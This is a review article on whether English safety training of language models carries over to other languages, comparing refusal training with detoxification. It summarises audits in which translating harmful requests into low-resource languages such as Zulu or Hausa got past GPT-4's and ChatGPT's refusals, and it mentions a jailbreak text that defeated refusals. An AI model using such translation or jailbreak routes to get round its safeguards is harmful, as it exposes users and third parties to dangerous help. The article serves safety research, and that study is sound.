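# Does English safety training carry over to other languages? Refusing malicious requests compared with reducing toxic text

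## The two safety tasks and the contrast between them

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Before releasing a model to the public, developers usually give it safety training, which is further training on selected examples to make harmful output less likely. Most research on safety training concerns English, though people use the models in many other languages. Researchers have therefore asked whether training on English examples also makes a model safer in languages such as Spanish, Korean or Hausa, and they have found different answers for two kinds of safety training.

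In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) wrote that earlier work suggested preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse responses) transfers only to a limited extent across languages when its purpose is to protect a model against malicious instructions. They found that it transfers well for detoxification, which means training a model to produce less insulting, threatening, obscene or hateful text when it continues a passage. Training on English pairs alone reduced toxicity across 17 languages, in one model from 46.8% to 3.9% on a measure defined below. They cited four works for the earlier finding, including *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) and one that Yong and Bach had co-written.

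Li and colleagues suspected that transfer might depend on the task outside safety too. They pointed to question answering, where preference tuning on mostly English data had hurt performance in other languages, and to summarization, where a reward learned from English had worked well in other languages. A year later, the contrast still had no agreed explanation. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025), a review of nearly 300 publications, lists among the puzzles for future work why detoxification transfers effectively across languages and refusal training does not. Yong and Bach also co-wrote this survey, so it restates the contrast rather than independently confirming it. The evidence outside English is also thin. At the conferences and workshops it covers, the survey counted 118 safety publications on English alone in 2024, and 35 on all other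 languages and combinations of languages.

### What each task asks of a model

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests for harmful help. If a user asks a chatbot in Portuguese how to cheat an elderly neighbour out of her savings, the model should decline, in whatever words, and a reply that sets out a plan is a failure. The model may also do neither, and instead repeat the request or say something unrelated. This happens more often in languages that the model handles badly. Shen and colleagues therefore sort responses into harmful, harmless and irrelevant, where "harmless" means that the response declines the request. Deng and colleagues use nearly the same scheme, but call off-topic or incoherent replies "invalid".

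In the detoxification task, the model gets the beginning of a text rather than a request, and writes the next few words. The text might be the first half of an angry comment under a football report, in which the writer has started to abuse another reader. Almost any continuation is acceptable if it adds no abuse. The comment could become calmer, change the subject, or turn out to be a quotation in a news story.

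Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave this task its usual form in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from English web text, cut each in half, and had language models continue from the first half. Toxic openings produced the most toxic text, but even when an opening was not toxic, roughly half the time at least one of a model's 25 continuations was. The researchers scored the text with Perspective API, an automated service that gives high toxicity scores to rude or disrespectful remarks that would probably drive others out of a conversation. Li and colleagues used the same service and a multilingual successor to the test, with about 1,000 prompts that professionals had translated from English or that writers had composed for a particular language and culture.

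Success at one task does not imply success at the other. A polite guide to defrauding a neighbour contains nothing toxic by Perspective's definition, but refusal training should prevent a model from writing it.

### How preference tuning works

A model is usually trained in several stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) over an enormous collection of text. It learns nearly everything it knows of any language at this stage, and how much it learns of each language depends on the collection. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning then trains it on instructions paired with good responses. Much safety training happens in preference tuning, where each example consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better.

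The older way of using such comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a separate reward model to predict which response people prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its responses earn a higher predicted reward, with a penalty if it moves too far from its starting point. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that one formula can replace both steps. Li and colleagues used this method, known as direct preference optimization (DPO).

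The derivation is short. Maximising reward under that penalty has an exact solution: the best model gives each response its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, this equation expresses the reward of a response through the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The standard statistical model of preferences (the Bradley–Terry model) uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the awkward extra term cancels. The loss of Rafailov and colleagues, which is the quantity that training then has to make small, is easiest to read in two steps:

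$$
\Delta(x,y)=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},\qquad L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(x,y_w)-\Delta(x,y_l)]\big)\Big]
$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response (the winner), $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser), $\mathcal{D}$ the collection of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over them. The model in training has parameters $\theta$, and $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to response $y$ after prompt $x$. The same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this training, is $p_{\text{ref}}$. So $\Delta(x,y)$ is positive if training has made a response more probable and negative if it has made it less probable. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The positive constant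 $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference; Li and colleagues used 0.1 for the smaller models they trained in full. The formula has no separate penalty for drifting from the reference because, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, including the reference model implicitly provides one.

At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)$, or about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta=0.1$ the loss falls only to about 0.63. If the preferred response becomes a hundred times as probable and the rejected one a hundredth as probable, the loss is about 0.34. The loss depends only on how the two responses move relative to each other. Each training step pushes the preferred response up and the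 rejected one down, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's output can degenerate.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, built a collection of more than 4,000 refusal pairs in each of 12 European languages. Each pair has a harmful request as its prompt, a refusal as the preferred response, and an answer that complies as the rejected response. For the user who wants to cheat his neighbour, $x$ is his request, $y_w$ is a short refusal, and $y_l$ is a plan for the fraud. DPO rewards the model for making the refusal more probable after that request and penalises it for making the plan more probable. The collection has no innocent requests, so none of its examples penalise the model for refusing too much.

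Li and colleagues trained on 24,576 English detoxification pairs assembled by another research group. For the angry football comment, $x$ would be the opening, $y_w$ a continuation in which the writer complains about the referee, and $y_l$ one in which he insults the other reader. Training makes the complaint more probable and the insult less probable. Both responses continue the text, and neither is a refusal. The formula is the same for both tasks, so any difference between them must come from the pairs, the model, or how researchers tested the result.

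### Transfer, resource levels and the starting model

All of these probabilities belong to particular strings of text. If every pair is in English, the loss never directly rewards a refusal in Polish or penalises an insult in Korean. Any change in those languages must be indirect, and happens because the model uses some of the same parameters for several languages. Cross-lingual transfer is a change in behaviour in one language caused by training in another. Researchers call it "zero-shot" when the training contained no data in the language they test. "English-only training" means that all the safety examples are in English. Pretraining will usually have included other languages, and without them the safety training would have little to transfer to.

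The amount of text a model was trained on in each language matters a good deal, so researchers distinguish high-resource languages, which have much text available for training, from low-resource languages, which have little. There is no agreed boundary between them. Deng and colleagues classify languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They count a language as high-resource above 1%, medium between 0.1% and 1%, and low below 0.1%. Shen and colleagues take their two groups from a machine translation project, with French and Turkish among the high-resource languages and Hausa, Igbo and Urdu among the low. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020) uses six classes.

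Whether Czech counts as low-resource depends on the paper. Krasnodębska and colleagues, who work only with European languages, put it in their low-resource group along with Polish. Li and colleagues include it among 17 languages they describe as high- and mid-resource. A statement that safety training "fails in low-resource languages" can therefore refer to Czech in one paper and to Igbo in another. A language's resource level also varies between models, since developers may pretrain on very different mixtures of the same languages.

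The starting model is the model just before the safety training under study, and it may or may not be a base model. Shen and colleagues started from the base version of Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta. Krasnodębska and colleagues started from later Llama models that had already gone through instruction tuning but whose refusals other people had since removed. They wanted to watch the models learn to refuse again, and English training would have had little to improve in a model that still declined most requests in every language.

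### The three measures

Most studies of refusal report an attack success rate, which is the share of all malicious requests that receive a harmful response. The unsafe rate in Deng and colleagues is the same quantity under another name. For example:

- A researcher sends 200 malicious requests in one language.
- The model gives 150 refusals, 30 harmful responses and 20 irrelevant ones.
- The attack success rate is 30 / 200 = 15%.

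Irrelevant replies count in the denominator here, whereas the harmful rate that Shen and colleagues report leaves them out.

The toxicity measures work differently because the researcher samples many continuations of each prompt, 25 in Gehman and colleagues and again in Li and colleagues, and looks at the worst of them. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores as toxic, with 0.5 on Perspective's scale from 0 to 1 as the usual threshold. With four prompts:

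- The most toxic of the 25 continuations scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively.
- Two of these four scores reach 0.5.
- The toxicity probability is 2 / 4 = 50%.

Expected maximum toxicity uses the same worst scores but averages them without any threshold:

- The worst scores are again 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2.
- They add up to 2.0.
- The expected maximum toxicity is 2.0 / 4 = 0.5.

*Aya Model* (2024) points out that both figures rise with the number of samples drawn. This is why they can look alarming. If each continuation independently had a 2.5% chance of being toxic, about 47% of prompts would still yield at least one toxic continuation in 25. A toxicity probability of 47% therefore describes a very different model from an attack success rate of 47%.

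### Three possible explanations

The contrast may reflect a real difference in what the model learns from each task, with only detoxification carrying over well to other languages. Detoxification might only require making certain kinds of words less likely in any language, while refusal requires the model to recognize a harmful request and then change the whole course of its reply. If so, the gap should persist when the same model receives both kinds of English training by the same method and is tested on both tasks in the same languages.

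The contrast between the two tasks may instead come from the languages tested. Perspective API does not cover most of the languages in which others found refusal weakest, so Li and colleagues could not have tested detoxification in them. Among the 17 languages they did test, the improvement was smallest in Hindi, Korean and Czech for the model they examined most closely, and they said this agreed with earlier reports of poor transfer to low-resource languages. But they also cited Shen and colleagues for limited transfer to Chinese, and a difference in languages would not explain that, because Chinese is a high-resource language.

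The contrast may also come from differences in the models and training methods the studies used. Li and colleagues gave models a known amount of English training and could measure them before and after. Deng and colleagues mainly compared languages in ChatGPT and GPT-4, commercial products that already had safety training. Shen and colleagues trained their own models, but with methods other than DPO. They also tested the finished version of Llama 2, and noted that Meta had not disclosed which languages its safety data contained. Method may matter even within detoxification, since Li and colleagues mention an earlier attempt, using supervised training on a translation model, in which little carried over to other languages.

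A contrast could arise solely from whether researchers test only the finished model or also measure it before training. Suppose English training lowers the attack success rate from 80% to 2% in English and from 80% to 30% in Hausa. A researcher who tests only the finished model will report that its protection breaks down in Hausa, while one who also tested it before training will report that English training removed more than half of the harmful responses in Hausa.

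## Studies that found refusal weaker outside English

Li and colleagues cite four works for the claim that refusal training transfers poorly across languages. Most of the evidence in those works comes from audits, in which researchers test a finished model in several languages without knowing what safety training it received or in which languages. Only a training experiment, in which researchers choose the training and measure the model before and after it, can show how much of a model's safety came from English examples.

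All four studies tested models from 2023 that developers have since replaced, so their figures do not describe current products. They still matter because papers written in 2026 rely on them for claims about transfer.

### Audits of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other finished models

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, took 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public test collection, and translated them into twelve languages with Google Translate. They sent every version to the June 2023 release of GPT-4, translated the responses back into English, and labelled each one by hand as complying, refusing or unclear. In English, the model complied with five of the 520 instructions (0.96%). The rate was below 4% in Italian, Ukrainian, Chinese and Arabic, and between 6% and 14% in Hindi, Hebrew, Thai and Bengali. It was higher in the four languages that the researchers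 classed as low-resource: 16% in Guarani, 29% in Hmong, 43% in Scots Gaelic and 53% in Zulu.

Other papers usually quote this study's combined rate of 79%, which is the share of instructions that GPT-4 complied with in at least one of the four low-resource languages. The average rate across those four languages is 35%. The combined rate is 22% for the four mid-resource languages and 11% for the four high-resource languages. A combined rate is a fair estimate of what a persistent attacker could achieve, but it overstates the risk in any one language.

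About two thirds of the responses in Hmong and Guarani were unclear. GPT-4 repeated phrases, misread the instruction, or only identified the language and translated the text. Without these unclear responses, which Shen and colleagues also exclude from their harmful rate, GPT-4 complied with 86% of the remaining instructions in Hmong, 76% in Zulu, 49% in Scots Gaelic and 47% in Guarani. This moves Hmong from third place to first. Its low attack success rate was due more to unclear responses than to refusals, since GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the Hmong instructions.

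In their abstract, Yong and colleagues attribute the weakness to unequal safety training data. They are more careful in their limitations section, where they write that they show how translation gets past GPT-4's safeguards but not why, because OpenAI has not disclosed how the model learned these languages.

Deng and colleagues, the second group, worked with human translations. They began with a pilot of 15 requests in 30 languages, in which ChatGPT's average unsafe rate rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource ones. OpenAI had published those 15 requests as examples that could get past a model's safeguards, so they were unusually hard. For the main test, called MultiJail, Deng and colleagues added 300 requests from an existing collection and had native speakers translate all 315 into nine languages, three at each resource level. The rates were now much lower:

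| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

Machine translation made little difference, raising ChatGPT's average outside English from 10.2% to 11.2%. GPT-4 graded the responses, and its labels had closely matched human evaluators' labels in the pilot.

ChatGPT's steady rise in unsafe responses depends heavily on Bengali, where its unsafe rate was 28%. The low-resource average was 14.9%, so the other two languages, Swahili and Javanese, must have averaged about 8%, below the medium-resource average. The results firmly support a difference between English and other languages, but with just three languages at each level, they only loosely support a smooth decline in safety from one resource level to the next.

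The researchers also repeated the test with a widely shared English text, written to defeat refusals, attached to each request. ChatGPT had refused nearly all the plain requests in English, but with this text attached its unsafe rate rose to 72% in English and to an average of 81% in other languages. The resource level of the language now made little difference.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *All Languages Matter*, tested four models on XSafety, a set of 2,800 prompts in each of ten widely spoken languages. They drew most of the prompts from a Chinese safety test, removed those tied to Chinese culture, and paid professional translators to correct machine translations in two rounds. ChatGPT gave unsafe responses to 1.0% of the English prompts and to an average of 15.9% in the other nine languages. Its highest rate was 37.4%, in Bengali. Google's PaLM 2 gave unsafe responses to 10.3%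 of the English prompts and to an average of 18.7% in the other languages.

XSafety covers 14 kinds of problem, and refusal is the right response to only some of them. One category consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday dangers, such as which of two ways of keeping warm is unsafe. ChatGPT had more trouble with these than with any other category. A wrong answer here shows that the model did not understand the danger, but it doesn't measure the model's willingness to refuse. Another category covers insulting and disrespectful content, so it is closer to detoxification than to refusal. XSafety is a poor fit for the contrast that Li and colleagues draw because it mixes the two tasks and adds a test of general knowledge.

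ChatGPT also graded the responses, after translation into English, and human annotators found 88.5% of its verdicts correct. Because many of the differences between languages were only a few percentage points, the researchers were concerned about this error rate and had people judge 4,000 responses from ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat, the finished version of Meta's Llama 2. The annotators judged 2.3% of ChatGPT's English responses unsafe, and 5.8% to 10.6% of those in seven other languages. English was still the safest language, but for several languages the gap was narrower than in ChatGPT's own grading.

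Wang and colleagues report that Llama 2 Chat was less safe than Vicuna, another open model, in English but safer in other languages, where their average unsafe rates were 23.6% and 33.4%. This comparison is misleading because the average for Llama 2 Chat leaves out Arabic and Bengali, which they listed as unsupported and in which Vicuna did very badly. Over the seven languages that both models share, Vicuna averages 23.2%, almost the same as Llama 2 Chat, and is safer in five of them.

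Rates from different audits are also hard to compare. In XSafety, Vicuna gave unsafe responses to 6% of English prompts. Deng and colleagues tested another version of Vicuna on MultiJail and found unsafe responses to 57% of English prompts. The choice of prompts can change the rate far more than the choice of language does in most of these tables.

In the fourth audit, the first part of their work, Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on prompts from the same source as Yong and colleagues, but used a different translation system and had GPT-4 itself judge the responses. The harmful rate was between 0% and 2% in all nine high-resource languages. In nine low-resource languages, it ranged from 25% in Mongolian to 38% in Igbo. The following rate, which is the share of all responses that were relevant, was at least 98% in the high-resource languages and between 65% and 82% in the low-resource ones.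 The paper's introduction gives a harmful rate of 35% for low-resource languages, but the rates for the individual languages average 30%.

The attack success rate is the harmful rate multiplied by the following rate. For GPT-4 in these nine languages, it is between 18% and 27%, within the range that Yong and colleagues found.

The audits agree well where they overlap. GPT-4 complied with 13.3% of malicious requests in Bengali in one study and 12.7% in another, although the requests and translations differed. In Chinese, three groups measured compliance rates of 2.7%, 3.5% and 0%. It is very likely that GPT-4 in 2023 refused less reliably in languages with less text available.

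It is much harder to infer anything about transfer from these results, because outsiders don't know which languages OpenAI's safety data covered. GPT-4 refused 45% of the instructions in Scots Gaelic. If the safety data contained no Scots Gaelic, those refusals suggest that training in other languages partly carried over, even though the low rate looks like a failure of protection. GPT-4 refused 92% of the instructions in Hindi, but if OpenAI trained it on Hindi refusals, that rate is not evidence of transfer from English.

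In Wang and colleagues' audit, ChatGPT was more than 9 points safer than PaLM 2 in English but less than 3 points safer in other languages. They took this as a sign that safety work done mostly in English generalizes only in part. But the two products differed in other ways. The researchers roughly estimated that PaLM 2 had seen a much larger share of non-English text in pretraining than ChatGPT, using the published figures for OpenAI's GPT-3 in place of ChatGPT's.

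They also instructed ChatGPT, in English, to think in English and then respond in the user's language. Over three categories and four languages, the average unsafe rate fell from 16.8% to 9.7%. In Russian it fell from 13.0% to 2.7%, but in Japanese only from 23.7% to 20.3%. The instruction did not change the model itself, so in Russian, at least, ChatGPT could already recognize most of these requests as ones to refuse, but often failed to refuse them when the conversation was entirely in Russian.

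Deng and colleagues also tested SeaLLM-v2, a model built and tuned for Southeast Asian languages, and found it safer in those languages than ChatGPT and GPT-4. This suggests that the large commercial models' weakness there came from their training, though an audit cannot show which stage was responsible.

### Experiments that trained a model

Deng and colleagues also gave ChatGPT further safety training. They had it write 50 English examples and translate them into the nine other languages. Of the 50, 15 showed a safe response to a harmful request and 35 were ordinary questions with answers. After training on the resulting 500 examples, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate outside English fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. A larger share of safety examples made the model safer but reduced its accuracy on general tests. The experiment shows that very little data can help when it covers the languages in question.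 It cannot show zero-shot transfer, because the training included every language in the test and the researchers did not report results for training on the 50 English examples alone.

Shen and colleagues ran the only experiment in the four works that isolates training in English. They trained the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between responses, published by Anthropic. They tested the model in five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu).

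The main runs used a mixture of the training data translated into all ten languages. One version used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses, and the other added reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Before training, the harmful rate was similar in both language groups, averaging 77.4% in the high-resource languages and 80.4% in the low-resource ones. Supervised training lowered it by 20.0 points in the high-resource languages and 9.8 points in the low-resource ones. With RLHF the reductions were 11.4 and 2.4 points. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with far more data in unknown languages, had a harmful rate 41.8 points below the base model's in the high-resource group and 23.4 points below in the low-resource group.

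The published table of improvements gives larger reductions for the high-resource languages: 23.0, 14.4 and 44.8 points. Shen and colleagues appear to have subtracted the high-resource results from 80.4, the starting value of the low-resource group, instead of from 77.4. Their text seems to make the reverse mistake, since it describes the low-resource reductions as less than 7% for supervised training and around 20% for Llama 2 Chat, which fits a subtraction from 77.4. Each error makes the gap look about three points wider. The gap remains after correction, but Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, repeats the uncorrected contrast between 45% and 20% and credits it to Deng and colleagues.

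The model in these runs trained on data in every language, so the runs do not test zero-shot transfer. They do show that training on the same examples, translated into each language, does not make a model equally safe in each. Other runs tested transfer by using data in one language at a time. Shen and colleagues give full results for two of these training languages, English and Kamba, in an appendix. The harmful rates for the English runs are below, with the supervised run on all ten languages for comparison.

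| Tested language | Before training | Supervised, English only | RLHF, English only | Supervised, all ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86% | 43% | 60% | 52% |
| Chinese | 76% | 68% | 74% | 59% |
| Spanish | 79% | 73% | 68% | 54% |
| Portuguese | 76% | 68% | 67% | 60% |
| French | 70% | 76% | 72% | 62% |
| Mongolian | 83% | 85% | 76% | 73% |
| Kamba | 74% | 76% | 83% | 73% |
| Igbo | 82% | 80% | 87% | 70% |
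| Hausa | 89% | 85% | 78% | 69% |
| Urdu | 74% | 72% | 72% | 68% |

English-only supervised training halved the rate of harmful responses in English but changed it little in other languages. In the other four high-resource languages, the average fell by 4 points, from about 75% to 71%, though the rate rose in French. In the five low-resource languages, the average fell by less than one point, from 80.4% to 79.6%. The paper prints the second average as 81.6%, which does not match its figures for the individual languages. The RLHF version lowered the rate by 26 points in English, by an average of 5 points in the other high-resource languages, and by about 1 point in the low-resource ones.

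Shen and colleagues summarize their single-language runs by saying that training on high-resource data improves only high-resource languages. This overstates how much the English run helped high-resource languages other than English. The average over all five high-resource languages fell by almost 12 points, but English itself contributed 8.6 of them, so the main divide in these results is between English and every other language.

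Li and colleagues cite this work as evidence of limited transfer to Chinese, and the appendix supports them. The harmful rate in Chinese fell by 8 points under supervised training and by 2 under RLHF, compared with 43 and 26 points in English. But transfer to Spanish, Portuguese and French was about as weak, so the result does not suggest that Chinese is unusually difficult. Training that included Chinese examples lowered the Chinese rate by only 17 points, so English examples alone produced nearly half that reduction. Chinese text is plentiful on the web, but it made up only 0.13% of Llama 2's pretraining data, according to figures that Wang and colleagues collected.

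Training on Kamba, a language of Kenya, did not make the model safer in Kamba. Supervised training on Kamba data left the harmful rate in Kamba at 75%, against 74% before, and RLHF on Kamba raised it to 78%. Poor transfer can therefore hardly explain why English examples failed there too. Shen and colleagues attribute the weakness to the small amount of text in low-resource languages used in pretraining. Bad translations are another possible cause, since all of the Kamba training data was machine-translated, and the researchers acknowledge that translation errors may have affected their results.

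The RLHF runs also suffered from a weak reward model. In the mixed-language training, it picked the better of two responses 63% of the time in high-resource languages but 49% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance. Its rewards in languages such as Hausa and Igbo therefore carried almost no information, so the poor RLHF results there are stronger evidence about the reward model than about whether refusal can transfer.

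The most serious difficulty with the experiment concerns the harmful rate itself. Base Llama 2 ignored most requests or answered them with nonsense. Its following rate was 26% in English and 18% in Igbo, so the harmful rates before training describe only a minority of the responses. Multiplying the two rates gives a different view of English-only supervised training:

- Before training, 86% of the relevant English responses were harmful and 26% of all responses were relevant, so about 22% of all responses were harmful.
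- After training, 43% of the relevant responses were harmful and 45% of all responses were relevant, so about 19% of all responses were harmful.

The attack success rate in English hardly changed. Refusals in English rose from about 4% to 26% of all responses, but they mostly replaced irrelevant replies. In Chinese, refusals rose only from about 9% to 13%. This recalculation therefore still supports the conclusion that refusal transferred weakly, but not the claim that training made the model much less harmful in English.

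For Llama 2 Chat, the choice of measure reverses the result. Its harmful rate was 36% in high-resource languages and 57% in low-resource ones. But its following rate was 91% in high-resource languages and only 37% in low-resource ones, so its attack success rate works out at about 32% and 21% respectively. In their own test, Deng and colleagues similarly found that Llama 2 Chat gave few unsafe responses but many invalid ones, and tended to reply in English. The harmful rate is the better guide to whether a model has learned to refuse requests it understands, while the attack success rate measures how often it will produce something dangerous in a given language.

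The results are also noisy. Under English-only RLHF, the harmful rate rose by 9 points in Kamba and fell by 11 in Hausa, and nothing in the training explains the difference. Shen and colleagues give one figure for each language and method, without repeated runs or margins of error, so individual differences of a few points, including the 2-point and 8-point changes in Chinese, may not mean much. The overall pattern is more reliable, because both training methods produced a large improvement in English and a small average improvement elsewhere.

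The four works give strong evidence that the commercial models of 2023 refused less reliably outside English. Their direct evidence about how English-only refusal training affects refusal in other languages comes only from two runs of one model with 7 billion parameters, which had been trained on little text in most of the languages and could barely follow instructions.

### Refusal across languages in 2026

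More recent audits have tested newer models and languages that the early ones left out. Faruna built the Linguistic Safety Robustness (LSR) benchmark for four West African languages and tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on it in January 2026. The model refused about 90% of the harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a language with about two million speakers.

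The benchmark has only 14 requests per language, so a single response moves the refusal rate by 7 points. The English requests were blunt, while Faruna placed those in other languages in a cultural setting, such as a historical story or a record of folklore. A model might also have refused less often in English if those requests had been framed this way. The design changes language and framing together, so it cannot establish Faruna's claim that language was the dominant factor.

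The scoring may exaggerate the gap further. A program looked for English phrases of apology or refusal and also counted very short replies as refusals. If Gemini declined a Hausa request with a long reply in Hausa, the program would have counted the reply as compliance, a weakness that Faruna acknowledges. The benchmark's summary score also contains an error. Faruna defines it as the proportion of English refusals that disappear in the other language, which for Igala would be 1 − 35/90, or 0.61, but the printed value of 0.55 is the difference between the two rates. The LSR results make it likely that a widely used model still refused less often in these languages than in English at the start of 2026, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how much less.

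MultiLingual's *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer* reports a far larger audit than LSR. Welo Data, which sells multilingual training data for AI, tested ten leading models in 79 languages with 210,000 combinations of model and prompt. Spread evenly, that would be about 266 prompts for each model in each language, compared with 14 in LSR. The company concluded that safety protections do not carry over reliably from one language to another. The range of languages makes this finding worth noting, but it favours Welo Data's own product and needs confirmation from researchers without a commercial interest in the result.

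*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies selected from about 1,500 search results and found that the gap persists. Among the work it summarizes, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested 12 Indian languages and found that models were less safe in those with fewer resources. They also found that requiring replies in a fixed format made models refuse more often but did not make them harder to attack. Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2025) reported that optimized attacks succeeded considerably more often in Polish than in English, although Polish has much more text available than Hausa or Igala.

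Some of the harms in the review come from false information rather than a failure to refuse malicious requests. Inuwa-Dutse found in 2025 that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, recommended toxic local products as safe for people when used in Hausa. A user who asks about such a product may have no bad intention. Better refusal training in English would not obviously prevent this, because the model would need accurate information about the product and its dangers.

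The review also states that safety learned in English does not transfer reliably to other languages. Lemofouet and colleagues cite the GPT-4 audit by Yong and colleagues for this claim, and Shen and colleagues for the link to uneven pretraining. They also repeat the figure of 79% for low-resource languages and compare it with a rate below 15% for high-resource ones, but the first figure combines four languages and the second is for individual languages. Compared like for like, the figures are 79% and 11%, or 35% and 3% on average. The newer audits, like those of 2023, test finished models whose safety data outsiders have not seen, so they can show that a gap persists but not how far English safety training carries over.

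## Experiments on detoxification with English data alone

Research on detoxification consists mostly of training experiments, so it bears on transfer more directly than the audits of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### The experiment by Li, Yong and Bach

Li and colleagues trained their models on 24,576 English preference pairs that Lee and colleagues had published. The prompts in these pairs are passages of encyclopedia text, such as an account of a song's chart position. Each has two machine-written continuations, one toxic and one not. The test prompts come from RTP-LX, the multilingual successor to RealToxicityPrompts, and about 40% of them contain toxic words. To do well, a model had to apply what it learned from English encyclopedia text to hostile prompts in languages such as Korean and Polish.

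Before training, each model generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens for every prompt, and Perspective API scored them for toxicity. There were about 1,000 prompts in each of 17 languages, so each model produced roughly 425,000 continuations. The researchers then trained the model on the English pairs with DPO, stopped when its loss on held-out pairs no longer improved, and repeated the test.

They did this with six models. mGPT and the two sizes of BLOOM are multilingual base models. Aya-23 is tuned to follow instructions in 23 languages, while Llama 2 and Llama 3 were trained mostly on English text. The table gives averages over the 17 languages. Perplexity measures fluency, and lower is better.

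| Model | Parameters trained | Toxicity probability before | After | Perplexity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | all | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | all | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | adapters only | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | adapters only | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | adapters only | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3 | 19.9 |
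| Aya-23 8B | adapters only | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8 | 18.3 |

Toxicity probability fell in every model, by 59% to 92% of its starting value. Because the measure depends on the worst of 25 continuations, it somewhat understates the improvement in a typical one. If the continuations were independent, the chance that a given one was toxic would have fallen from about 3.3% to 1.1% in Aya-23 and from 2.5% to 0.16% in mGPT.

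The 17 languages appear to include English, since Perspective covers 17 languages, including English. If so, the averages are not purely zero-shot, but English has little effect on them. Even if mGPT had produced no toxic English after training, its average over the other 16 languages would be only 4.1%.

Llama 2 allows the closest comparison with refusal. When Shen and colleagues trained the same base model on English preference data, its harmful rate in Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French fell by an average of only 4 or 5 points. After English detoxification, its toxicity probability fell by 34 points over 17 languages that include those four. A weak command of other languages therefore cannot fully explain why refusal transferred so poorly in Llama 2. But the two groups used different training methods and measures, so the comparison does not show that the task caused the difference.

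General preference training may also reduce toxicity in other languages. Li and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues (2024), who found lower toxicity across languages in versions of Llama 2 tuned on large, varied preference datasets. One of these was Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the dataset with which Shen and colleagues found little transfer of refusal. It is hard to tell which examples reduced toxicity because the datasets covered many subjects. Li and colleagues used only toxicity pairs to avoid this problem.

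### Why the larger models improved less

Toxicity fell furthest in the two smallest models, mGPT and BLOOM 1.7B, in which Li and colleagues trained every parameter. For the larger models they used QLoRA, which uses less memory because it freezes the original model and trains only small added components called adapters. This meant training less than 2% of the parameters, which they think is very likely why the larger models remained more toxic. To check, they trained BLOOM 1.7B both ways, with the same settings and number of steps, and the adapter version remained more toxic.

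This supports their explanation, but they did not train any of the larger models in full, so size may also have played a part. Their explanation also fits the rise in perplexity, which was 26% and 37% in the two models they trained in full and 13% to 22% in the others. Full training probably changed the models more, with both good and bad effects.

The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, may have contributed. The researchers used the same rate for the adapters as for full training. In a separate test of five rates on mGPT, lower rates removed less toxicity but also damaged fluency less. The figures for the larger models therefore probably understate how much toxicity English training could remove from them.

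### Costs in fluency and variety

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Here, a separate multilingual model scored each continuation given its prompt, and perplexity rose for all six models. Li and colleagues point out that part of this rise comes from the prompts. After an abusive opening, further abuse is often the most predictable continuation, so a model that changes the subject gets a higher perplexity even if its sentence is well formed.

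Some models also became more repetitive. The proportion of distinct words in the continuations fell from 0.51 to 0.43 in Aya-23 and from 0.53 to 0.48 in Llama 3. The paper says the drop was largest in the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but BLOOM 7.1B's output became slightly more varied.

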